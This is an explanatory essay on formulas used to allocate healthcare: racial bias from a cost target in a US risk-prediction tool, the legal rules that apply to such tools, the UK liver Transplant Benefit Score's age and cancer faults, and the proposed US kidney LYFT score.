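Oregon and England used formulas to rank treatments, while many American hospitals and insurers use them to rank patients and decide who gets extra help with chronic illness. "High-risk care management" programmes provide this help through dedicated nurses, additional primary care appointments and closer coordination of treatment. These programmes are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, health organisations apply commercial risk-prediction tools of this kind to roughly 200 million Americans a year.

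*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The developers had left race out of the data, and patients with the same score went on to cost about the same whatever their race. The bias came from the target variable, because the model predicted what patients would cost and hospitals used that prediction as a measure of how much care patients needed.

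### One score, two cutoffs

The model works from the previous year's insurance claims, which list each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. From these it predicts total medical spending in the coming year. The hospital in the study ranks patients by this prediction and applies two cutoffs:

- Above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identifies the patient for the programme.
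- Between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it refers the patient to their primary care doctor, who receives extra information from the records and considers whether the programme would help.

The aim is to find the patients who would benefit most. Hospitals assume these are the patients who most need care, and the developers measure need by spending.

The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. All were insured under contracts that make the hospital share the financial risk of high spending. For each patient, the researchers had the model's score, the insurance claims used to calculate it, and later costs, diagnoses and test results. Outsiders rarely have this much data on a commercial model, so they usually have to guess why its results differ between groups.

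### Calibrated on cost but not on illness

Statistical definitions of fairness can conflict, so Obermeyer and colleagues had to choose one. They used calibration. A score R is calibrated across the two groups for an outcome Y if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

meaning that Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. Whether this score passes depends on which outcome Y is:

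| Outcome | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $4,995 | $5,147 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5 percent of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 3.8 | 4.8 |

Costs differed by only 3 to 4 percent, but at the automatic cutoff Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients. Black patients also had worse test results for diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol than White patients with the same score. Their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a gap that earlier research associates with a 30 percent difference in mortality.

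On average, Black patients had 58 percent more chronic conditions than White patients, but their care cost only 12 percent more. An auditor who looked only at average scores and the share of patients above the automatic cutoff would have missed the problem, and might have concluded that the tool favoured Black patients. Their average score was slightly higher than that of White patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th), and they made up 17.7 percent of the patients above the cutoff, though only about 12 percent of the sample.

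To estimate how many places were affected, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

### Why an accurate forecast of cost understates illness

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose a hospital's White patients cost $3,000 a year per condition, and its Black patients cost $1,800 less in total than White patients with the same number of conditions. If the cutoff is $12,000, a White patient reaches it with four conditions. A Black patient with four costs $10,200 and would need 4.6 to reach it, which in practice means five.

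The forecast in this example is perfect, so a more accurate one would not help. At any given score,

difference in cost = $3,000 × difference in conditions − $1,800,

where each difference is the Black average minus the White average. If the score is calibrated on cost, the left side is zero and Black patients have 0.6 more conditions. If it is calibrated on illness, the difference in conditions is zero and Black patients cost $1,800 less. As long as the spending gap exists, no score can be calibrated on both, and the developers have to decide which one matters.

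The gap remains even without race in the data, because the model still uses last year's costs and procedures, and a patient who got little care last year is likely to get little next year.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain why Black patients cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that one reason is poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor because of distance, transport, work or childcare. Another is that discrimination and distrust may reduce the care that Black patients seek or receive. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Black patients in Obermeyer's study had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

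More than a third of the $1,801 gap comes from differences in which illnesses patients have, since some are cheaper to treat than others, rather than from less care for the same illness. The gap fell to $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions instead of the same number of conditions.

The mechanism does not depend on race itself, so it should also disadvantage a White patient who lives far from a clinic and seldom goes, although the study was not designed to test this.

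### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same inputs, again without race, and the same training method, and differed only in what they predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year.

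The table describes the patients whom each model placed above the 97th percentile:

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from predicting total cost to predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models as performing similarly on all outcomes, which slightly overstates the similarity. The group's share of total costs fell from 16.5 to 12.1 percent, a drop of about a quarter, which would matter to an insurer. But the patients selected by the illness model had about 40 percent more of the active chronic conditions.

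The results for avoidable costs are stronger evidence against the usual practice of predicting total costs. These are the costs the programme has a chance of reducing, and the illness model captured almost as much of them (18.2 percent) as the total-cost model did (18.7 percent). The model trained on avoidable costs captured the most, 21.5 percent, and the share of Black patients in its top group was one and a half times the share in the total-cost model's top group.

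The 26.7 percent in this experiment is a better guide to what a new target could achieve than the 46.5 percent from the simulated swaps. The swaps relied on the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are unavailable when a model makes its predictions. They also moved only Black patients above the cutoff, although some White patients below it were presumably sicker than some of those above it.

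### How much the doctors corrected

Enrolment in the programme depended on the score, doctors' decisions and administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. Only 1.3 percent of the yearly records in the study belonged to enrolled patients, although 3 percent were above the automatic cutoff.

Doctors could have used this freedom to make up for the score's bias. To see whether they did, the researchers compared actual enrolment with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places:

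| Who gets the places | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The patients who actually enrolled | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random patients with the same scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| The sickest patients with the same scores, as predicted by the illness model | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| The patients with the highest predicted costs | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| The patients with the most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

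The Black share of enrolled patients was less than one percentage point higher than if patients had been chosen at random, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The enrolled patients also had no more chronic conditions than random patients with the same scores. The patients that the illness model selected from the same score bands had almost twice as many.

This is weak support for the idea that a doctor's review makes a biased score safe, but it does not prove that the doctors chose badly. Their task was to judge who would benefit, and they may have known which patients would answer the nurse's calls or had nobody at home to help them. The study measured costs and illnesses, so it could not show whether the doctors chose well on those grounds.

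### The manufacturer's test

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The two sides then kept the patients, the inputs and the training process the same, but replaced the target, future cost, with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. The change required no special statistical technique for fairness, and the model still did not use race.

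That is strong evidence that the target caused most of the bias, since the manufacturer's data came from far beyond one hospital. It is weaker evidence that the new score was fair, because the index included a prediction of health and was then tested against a count of chronic conditions. A model that takes illness into account should do better on a measure of illness, almost by construction. A harder test would use outcomes that played no part in the target, such as blood sugar or kidney function.

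In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a predictor that would cover several dimensions of health, and they hoped a future version of the product would include it. Eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the study for Scientific American's article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The study did not name the product or its maker.

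### The case for cost, and the limits of counting illnesses

Cost is a defensible target. Insurers already record it for every patient, and many datasets include it in a form that needs no cleaning. Obermeyer told Scientific American that it is "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has". Cost also gives more weight to conditions that need more treatment, whereas a simple count of conditions gives high blood pressure and heart failure equal weight.

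These programmes are also meant to save money, and the patients who are about to cost the most seem to offer the largest savings. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies have built similar models. The Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used models by how accurately they predicted cost, so a developer who switched to predicting illness would probably have scored worse.

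The savings argument for predicting total cost is weaker than it looks, because care management reduces only some costs. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, it works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost also includes planned operations and other treatment that nurses could not and should not prevent. A hospital that cared only about money would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total cost.

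Counting illnesses also has problems. A chronic condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it, which usually requires a visit to a doctor. If Black patients have more trouble getting care, they may also have more undiagnosed illness, and a model trained on diagnoses will still underestimate their need, though probably by less than a model trained on cost. Using a count could also reward hospitals for recording more diagnoses, even if their patients were no sicker.

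More fundamentally, neither cost nor the number of illnesses measures how much a patient would benefit from extra care. A patient with seven well-managed conditions may gain little from another nurse, while someone with uncontrolled diabetes and no regular doctor may gain a great deal. Yet the first patient would rank higher by number of illnesses, and quite possibly by cost. Targeting the neediest assumes that they gain most, which was not true of the financial-aid reminders sent to American students.

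The assumption's effect on the comparison between Black and White patients is also unclear. If Black patients get less care for the same illnesses, extra care might help them more than it helps equally sick White patients. In that case even a score calibrated on illness would give them too few places. But if they get less care because of poor transport or inflexible jobs, the same problems may keep them from the programme's appointments. A randomised trial among patients near the cutoff would show which effect is stronger.

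### The federal rule on decision tools

American law regulates tools like this one, but how far it covers accidental racial bias has become less certain. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this to "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. The *Federal Register* (2024) confirms that this includes artificial intelligence, and mentions risk prediction and resource allocation in describing the tools. Software for scheduling or staffing falls outside the definition, according to the law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*.

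The regulation, as eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) reproduces it, has three parts:

1. Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must not discriminate through their use of such tools.
2. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
3. For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

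The first part took effect on 5 July 2024, and organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the other two. The regulation does not specify how often they must check a tool.

The second part addresses bias in a model's inputs, but the cost model's bias came from its target, cost. The model didn't use race as an input, but it did use age and sex, so a hospital would still have to identify it. On a plain reading, the hospital would then have to reduce the risk of racial discrimination too. If a developer dropped age and sex and predicted cost from past spending alone, the model could remain just as biased without a hospital having to identify it, and only the general prohibition would apply.

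In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity, but HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) states that the rest remains in force. The section on decision tools was still in the code in July 2026. It is uncertain how far the government means to enforce it. Before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology noted that the department had reorganised and taken several compliance resources offline, which made its intentions "less clear".

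A larger change came on 23 July 2026, when HHS announced the end of disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, which cover discrimination by race, colour and national origin. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, lists the ban on criteria with a discriminatory effect among the provisions removed. The department will still consider statistical disparities, but as evidence of intentional discrimination.

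The cost model is close to a textbook case of disparate impact. Its developers left out race and chose a target that the whole industry used, so discriminatory intent would be very hard to show. LeadingAge stresses that the change is limited to Title VI, and the section on decision tools belongs to a different regulation. But that regulation relies on the Title VI rules for its specific prohibitions on racial discrimination, and those rules no longer cover unintended effects. A hospital could argue that the section on decision tools has narrowed in the same way. A patient could reply that the section's general prohibition does not depend on the Title VI rules, and that a duty to reduce the risk of discrimination makes little sense if it covers only deliberate acts.

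## Scoring the benefit of a liver transplant in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has tried to rank patients for donated livers by benefit, whereas a hospital that ranks patients by predicted cost or illness is at best ranking them by need. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body in charge of organ donation, has used two statistical models to predict how long each patient on the waiting list would live with a particular liver and without it. The difference between the two predictions is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

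The models count survival only up to five years, so the decades a young patient may gain from a transplant barely affect the score. Older patients rank well above younger ones whose disease is equally severe. A separate fault gave patients with liver cancer too little priority until NHSBT revised the models in 2022.

### From regional offers to a national ranking

Before 2018, NHSBT offered a liver to the transplant centre for the donor's area, and the doctors there chose a patient according to need. The usual measure of need was UKELD, a score that uses a few blood tests to predict the risk of death on the waiting list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* notes that the country has only seven liver transplant centres, which do not compete for money. It also notes that British policy judges an offering scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the list, which, unlike survival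 from the day of surgery, takes account of patients who die waiting.

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the designers considered:

- Need: the sickest patient comes first. Fewer people die waiting, but the sickest may not live as long after the operation.
- Utility: the patient who would live longest after a transplant comes first. This gets the most life out of each liver, but sicker patients are more likely to die waiting.
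- Benefit: the patient who would gain the most extra days comes first. It is the hardest of the three to check.

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the designers chose between three ways of allocating livers. They used the national registry to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. Then, for patients whose records they had not used to build the models, they simulated who would have received each liver under the first model alone, the second alone and both combined. The combination did best when judged by deaths on the list and total years of life.

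The score is used to allocate only some donated livers. About half come from people who died after their heart stopped, and these still go to the nearest centre, where doctors choose the recipient. The national scheme covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury. It offers them first to patients who will die very soon without a transplant, in order of waiting time, and then to several small groups, such as children with a rare liver cancer and people who also need a heart or lungs. In the scheme's first two years, NHSBT offered 68 percent of the livers it covered by score.

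When a liver reaches the main waiting list, a random draw assigns it to the scored patients with a probability of 90 percent. Otherwise it goes to patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, who are ranked by waiting time because their illness severely reduces their quality of life but does not necessarily threaten their survival.

A patient with a high score is offered a liver, which their doctors can decline if it is unsuitable. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, reports a median of two named offers per donor and one patient who received 34 offers.

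### Two survival curves

The models use 28 variables, 21 about the patient and seven about the donor. Each produces a survival curve, which gives the probability of being alive on every future day. If S₁(t) is the probability that the patient is alive on day t after receiving the liver, and S₀(t) the probability without it, then

score = [S₁(1) + S₁(2) + … + S₁(1,825)] − [S₀(1) + S₀(2) + … + S₀(1,825)].

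Adding up the daily probabilities gives the expected number of days alive within five years. A patient who would die tomorrow without the liver and would certainly live five years with it would get the maximum score, about 1,825.

To draw a survival curve, the model starts from a reference patient. For people without cancer, the original waiting-list model used a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease who had joined the list in 2006, with specified blood results. The model then raises or lowers his risk of death for each way the real patient differs from him. If the reference patient has an 80 percent chance of surviving a year, someone at twice the risk has a 0.8² = 64 percent chance.

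### Why older patients score higher

Researchers in Edinburgh tested how the score treats age. They took the ages and blood results of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed between 2002 and 2023, filled in the other variables with representative synthetic data, and calculated everyone's score. The medians were:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
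|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, in days | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, in days | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

(The scores differ slightly from what subtraction gives, because the median of a difference is not the difference of the medians.)

The two groups were equally ill according to UKELD and the scores used by the United States and Eurotransplant, the organ exchange for several European countries. Neither of those systems gave priority by age. In Britain, some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

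Almost all of the gap comes from the waiting-list model. Older patients' predicted survival is 598 days shorter without a transplant and 26 days longer with one, so the 598 days make up about 96 percent of the difference.

This can be defended. If a 65-year-old dies sooner than a 35-year-old with the same blood results, a rule that puts the sickest first should take age into account. After the scheme began, more livers went to older patients and death rates on the waiting list evened out across ages. A system that ignored age might lead to more deaths among older patients.

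The defence depends on how accurate the predictions are, and the data behind them are limited. Most patients die, receive a transplant or leave the list within two years, so NHSBT has few recorded deaths after that point. Yet the model estimates survival without a transplant over a five-year period, and its typical prediction for a younger patient is 861 days, which is more than two years. Patients also leave the waiting-list data when they receive a liver, and these tend to be the sickest. Those who remain may be unusually resilient, which could make waiting look safer than it is.

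### What the five-year limit does

The five-year limit makes survival after a transplant look nearly the same for everybody. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85 percent of recipients survive five years, so most groups have an expected survival of about 4.5 years out of a possible five. The Edinburgh figures show the same pattern. The middle half of survival predictions for older patients spanned 65 days with a transplant and 329 days without one. For younger patients, the ranges were 89 and 716 days.

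Since the first number barely varies, the score is roughly

1,590 − predicted days without a transplant.

This shortcut gives 1,327 for the typical older patient and 729 for the typical younger one, close to the actual medians of 1,317 and 706. The score that NHSBT introduced to measure benefit therefore mostly measures need, though unlike UKELD it counts age as part of the risk.

Measuring benefit over a longer period can reverse how two patients rank. In an invented example where survival is known exactly, a 65-year-old would live one year without a transplant and 12 with it, while a 30-year-old would live three years without it and 35 with it.

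| Years counted | Gain for the 65-year-old | Gain for the 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 14 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 11 | 17 |
| No limit | 11 | 32 |

In this example, the older patient comes first with a five-year limit, but the younger one gains almost three times as much without a limit. Raising the limit to ten years doesn't change the ranking. The order reverses only when the limit exceeds 14 years, which gives the younger patient time to outlive the older one by more than the two-year head start. NHSBT could therefore collect several more years of follow-up and still rank the two patients the same way.

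Removing the limit would create a different age effect, because young adults would outrank most people over 60, including some who would die within weeks without a transplant. John Harris objects to QALYs on the grounds that each life counts equally, however many years treatment would add. His objection would apply in full to a score with no limit. A short horizon at least treats two patients alike if both would die at once without a liver and live five years with one.

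The designers gave a practical reason for the five-year limit, not this argument from principle. They said "data were readily available" for five years but not for longer.

### The warning and the reply

A patient group raised the problem through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme started. According to Narayanan and colleagues, it objected that the limit underestimates what younger patients gain, and that the model did not account for how many more years are lost when a young person dies. Children and small adults already had national priority for small livers, but other young adults would have to compete with everybody else. The group also mentioned the effect of a long wait on careers and families.

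The issue reached the wider public in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. She had learned by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. She found that her doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and that she had no right of appeal. An online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team let her see how the score treated age. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

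NHSBT replied that this was wrong. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because they had the highest score in the country for it. Another 285 in that age group had received one by other routes.

The figures disprove the claim that the score shuts out young adults altogether, but judging whether it treats them fairly would require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were. Younger patients relied on routes outside the score for about two-thirds of their transplants.

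In an NHSBT sample of 1,194 registrations from the scheme's first year, adults under 40 made up 17 percent of the patients and received 16 percent of the 559 transplants. People aged 60 and over made up 33 percent of the patients and received 38 percent of the transplants. This distribution favoured older patients, but much less than the scores alone would suggest, perhaps because doctors decline many offers and the liver then goes to a lower-ranked patient.

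### When cancer lengthened life

The other fault was more obviously an error. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, added cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease and changed nothing else. The patients' chance of an offer fell. The waiting-list model predicted that cancer would improve their survival without a transplant, by a factor of about 2.1 for a small tumour and 1.5 for a large one.

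For a patient with a predicted survival of 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one, a factor of 2.1 would raise the first number to about 550 and cut the score from 1,336 to about 1,050. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a pause during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or become too ill for a transplant.

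The fault probably arose because the designers fitted separate sets of models to patients with and without cancer, each with its own reference patient. The cancer patients in the registry may have been healthier in other ways, so their model predicted longer survival. Adding a tumour to a patient's record moved that patient to the cancer model. Each model could look sensible by itself, and the fault appeared only when somebody ran the same patient through both.

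Narayanan and colleagues compare the fault to a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did have a lower risk, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A reader commented on their essay that cancer is a harder case. Some patients with cancer have fairly stable livers, and their cancer can return after an early transplant. That may justify a lower priority for some of them, but not a prediction that a tumour prolongs life. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes a benefit score that avoids the switch by using one model for both groups.

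Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant had found the problem before the letter appeared. The organisation's November 2021 paper for its Liver Advisory Group, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, compared 14 versions of the score on the same 559 livers and 1,194 patients. The old survival curves were unstable because there were too few deaths beyond two years, and the result depended heavily on which registration year the model used as the reference. The working group preferred to build new curves from published death rates. For cancer, it used data on patients elsewhere who had been considered suitable for a transplant but had never received one.

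The group also had to decide how many livers should go to cancer patients, who made up 21 percent of the list. It rejected versions that ranked these patients first for fewer than 10 percent of donors or for more than 21 percent.

| | Deaths and removals for deterioration | Share of livers with a cancer patient ranked first | Estimated patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score then in use | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
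| Recommended version | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

NHSBT estimated that the recommended version would produce about 5 percent fewer years of life than the one it was to replace. The loss may not be real, because the estimates depend on uncertain survival curves. Still, the working group was willing to accept a lower estimate to get more equal access for cancer patients and predictions that doctors would find plausible.

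The same paper showed what the update would do to younger patients:

| Age | Patients in the sample | Received a liver in practice | Would receive one under the recommended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 29 | 96 | 51% | 39% |
| 30 to 39 | 109 | 39% | 38% |
| 40 to 49 | 171 | 38% | 31% |
| 50 to 59 | 409 | 45% | 41% |
| 60 to 69 | 379 | 55% | 63% |
| 70 and over | 15 | 33% | 80% |

The last two columns are not quite comparable, because the simulation gave each liver to the patient in first place, while in practice doctors declined offers. The statisticians attributed the shift to cancer patients, who are older on average. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the simulation gave livers to only 16 more cancer patients but to 39 more people aged 60 or over.

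Narayanan and colleagues wondered whether the developers had left the age problem alone in 2022 because they did not realise how severe it was. The developers at least knew that it disadvantaged younger patients. The paper to the advisory group reported that these patients would receive fewer livers than in practice, and fewer than their share of the waiting list, but still recommended the update.

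NHSBT introduced new estimates and survival curves on 4 October 2022. In May 2023 it made another manual correction, setting the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although the effect was statistically significant.

### Deaths on the waiting list

The strongest argument for the scheme is the clear fall in waiting-list deaths that Allen and colleagues found in its first two years. They also found that survival after a transplant did not get worse. Patients lived longer than before, counted from the day they joined the list.

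The longer record is less impressive. NHSBT's review of the first 90 months gives the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant, by year of joining the list:

| | Before the scheme | After the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 10 to 11% | 6 to 12% |
| Within two years | 12 to 14% | 9 to 14% |

Some years were much better than before 2018, and at least one was no better. The pandemic disrupted transplants during this period, and a change in the number of usable livers could raise or lower these figures.

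It is also hard to say how much of the early improvement came from the score, because NHSBT replaced regional offers with a national list on the day it introduced the score. Very sick patients could then receive livers from other parts of the country. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from the national list and a better measure of need, and that predictions of survival after a transplant contributed little. The narrow spread of those predictions fits this explanation. No centre ran a national list ranked by UKELD, which would have been the natural comparison.

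### Did the formula bring its own ethics?

Arvind Narayanan and three of the people who examined the liver score with him also worked on *Against Predictive Optimization*, which argues that basing decisions about people on predictions has recurring flaws and that institutions should often reject the practice. One of these flaws is a mismatch between what a system predicts (the target) and what it is meant to measure (the construct). The liver score predicts survival within five years but is meant to measure life gained. The group criticises the liver score less strongly than uses such as predicting crime, because doctors need to act fast when an organ arrives, health is more predictable than crime, and they accept that the new system saves more lives than the old one.

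Narayanan and colleagues do not necessarily oppose utilitarian allocation, but their main complaint is that it was adopted out of convenience and not by democratic decision. Predictive logic, they write, "bakes in a utilitarian worldview", because benefits are easier to add up than most other moral considerations. Many people think that patients born with a liver disease deserve priority over those who drank heavily. No committee wants to decide how many points to deduct for a history of drinking, and any number would meet fierce objections. A score that seems to follow from data lets the committee agree without having that argument.

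The reader who defended the cancer predictions answered that every system with too few organs needs a rule, and that the old rule was statistical too. UKELD is a formula fitted to the survival of past patients. Going back to this shorter formula would still involve moral choices. Ranking by UKELD assumes that the risk of dying soon matters more than how long a patient would live after a transplant, and combining it with regional offers made a patient's address matter as well.

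This reply is right about the old score, but it does not settle whether the new values were adopted unnoticed. The designers considered need, utility and benefit as separate goals, but compared them by counting deaths and years of life. That is a utilitarian test, and a rule built to maximise gains in survival should do well on it. Patients who cared most about time spent waiting, or about having had a chance at adult life, would have wanted other tests.

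However, the scheme as a whole is less utilitarian than its score. Waiting time determines priority among the most urgent patients, one liver in ten on the main list goes by lottery to people with variant syndromes, and the cancer update reduced the estimated life-years gained in order to make access more equal. Even the score mostly ranks people by how soon they would die without a transplant. The charge of sleepwalking best fits the five-year limit, which determines whether a 30-year-old or a 65-year-old comes first and which the designers chose because of the follow-up data they had.

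A benefit score can also penalise patients for behaviour they are blamed for, if that behaviour predicts a worse outcome. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* discusses predicting patients' behaviour and names greater benefit from scarce organs as the main advantage. If past drinking predicted shorter survival after a transplant, a model that included it would lower a drinker's score without anyone having to decide what drinkers deserve.

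Narayanan and colleagues suggest three repairs for the age effect. NHSBT could gather better data, stop using age, or require the ages of recipients to match what society considers fair. Under the third option, if NHSBT wanted a certain share of livers to go to people under 40, it would get the most benefit while meeting that target by adding the same bonus to every younger patient's score, just large enough to reach that share. A bonus of 300 points would mean NHSBT was willing to give up as many as 300 expected days of an older patient's life to help a younger one. Few committees would want to publish that number, but the five-year limit makes a similar trade implicitly.

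### The 2025 review

By 2025 NHSBT was reviewing whether to keep the scheme. In April seven patient organisations sent a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accepted that fewer people had died waiting, but asked NHSBT to reconsider the weight given to age, look beyond five years now that it had more data, publish the calculation in a form patients could understand, and include quality of life.

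The last request came from people whom a survival score serves badly. One patient, who got a transplant at 39, waited more than three years and became too ill to work or do much besides sleep on the sofa. Another, who got one at 27, had secretly planned to end their own life if it got any worse. Such suffering raises a patient's score only if it also makes death more likely.

NHSBT presented draft recommendations to patients on 23 September 2025. The response from PSC Support's *NLOS* page, dated six days later, supports most of them and gives their main points. (PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties.) The draft proposed:

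- a score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors in addition to UKELD;
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable;
- an appeals process for patients who think their priority is wrong;
- a tool that lets patients and doctors calculate scores;
- one system for patients with liver disease, cancer and variant syndromes, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.

The existing score already measures mostly need, so the move from benefit to need would change it less than the rule on age could. The age gap comes almost entirely from the waiting-list model, so a score that predicted the same survival for equally ill patients of any age would remove most of it. If older patients really do die sooner than equally ill younger ones, more of them would then die waiting. The word "unadjusted" leaves room for a compromise, but the weight given to age will depend on the adjustment.

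In a score based on need, poor quality of life on the waiting list would move a patient up, whereas in QALYs, poor health that treatment cannot cure makes each extra year count for less. The draft acknowledged that no validated tool yet exists to measure quality of life for this purpose. Whoever builds one will have to decide how much weight to give constant itching relative to a given risk of death, a kind of comparison that the five-year survival score had avoided.

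PSC Support also complained that NHSBT had failed for more than five years to make some changes its own advisers had agreed. Until a new system proves fair, the charity wants centres to keep choosing who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. Doctors have used those livers to help some patients who rank low on the national score.

In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reported that statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have. The following month, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the letter on the cancer fault and the Edinburgh study of age, and Mumford heads NHSBT's transplant statistics. The announcement did not include a formula or a starting date. NHSBT does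 not appear to have published a replacement for the Transplant Benefit Score by late 2026, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published that year, still describes the score as the rule for patients on the main list.

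## Weighing several goals in one score for kidneys and lungs in the United States

The British liver score ranks patients only by the days of life they are predicted to gain within five years. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules for donated organs, considered a similar score for kidneys in 2007. Patients and surgeons objected, and a compromise took effect only in 2014. In 2023 the network introduced a lung score that adds up points for several goals, including survival, access for children and short travel distances, with a published weight for each.

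### Years of life from a kidney

Dialysis, which cleans the blood by machine, can keep people with failed kidneys alive for years. In the early 2000s, American patients moved up the kidney list mainly by waiting. According to OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), this meant that long-lasting kidneys often went to people who would soon die with the kidney still working. Younger patients sometimes got kidneys that wore out, and then needed another. The network's kidney committee saw little sense in putting the patients closest to death first, because those who could gain most would have had to deteriorate on dialysis before their turn came.

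The committee proposed to rank patients by life years from transplant, or LYFT. For a particular patient and kidney,

LYFT = (T + 0.8 × D₁) − 0.8 × D₀,

where T is the number of years with a working transplant, D₁ the years back on dialysis after it fails, and D₀ the years on dialysis if the patient never gets a transplant. The factor of 0.8 comes from studies of patients' quality of life on dialysis, which makes LYFT close to a gain in quality-adjusted life years.

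In OPTN's example, a 55-year-old with diabetes would live 4.0 years on dialysis and 7.6 with a transplant, a gain of 3.6 years before any adjustment for quality. If the kidney worked for six of the 7.6 years, and each year on dialysis counted as 0.8, LYFT would be 6 + 1.28 − 3.2, or about 4.1.

The committee considered counting only the first five or ten years after a transplant, but decided against it because kidney recipients live too long for that. A federal target at the time was to raise the gain within five years of a transplant to 0.436 life-years, whereas OPTN put the average gain over whole lifetimes at 5.3 years. Estimates of the lifetime gain vary with the method. MIT's *How should we prioritize patients waiting for kidney transplants?* describes a study that accounted for patients' decisions about which kidneys to accept. The study estimated a gain of 9.29 years, compared with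 7.54 if kidneys went to patients at random.

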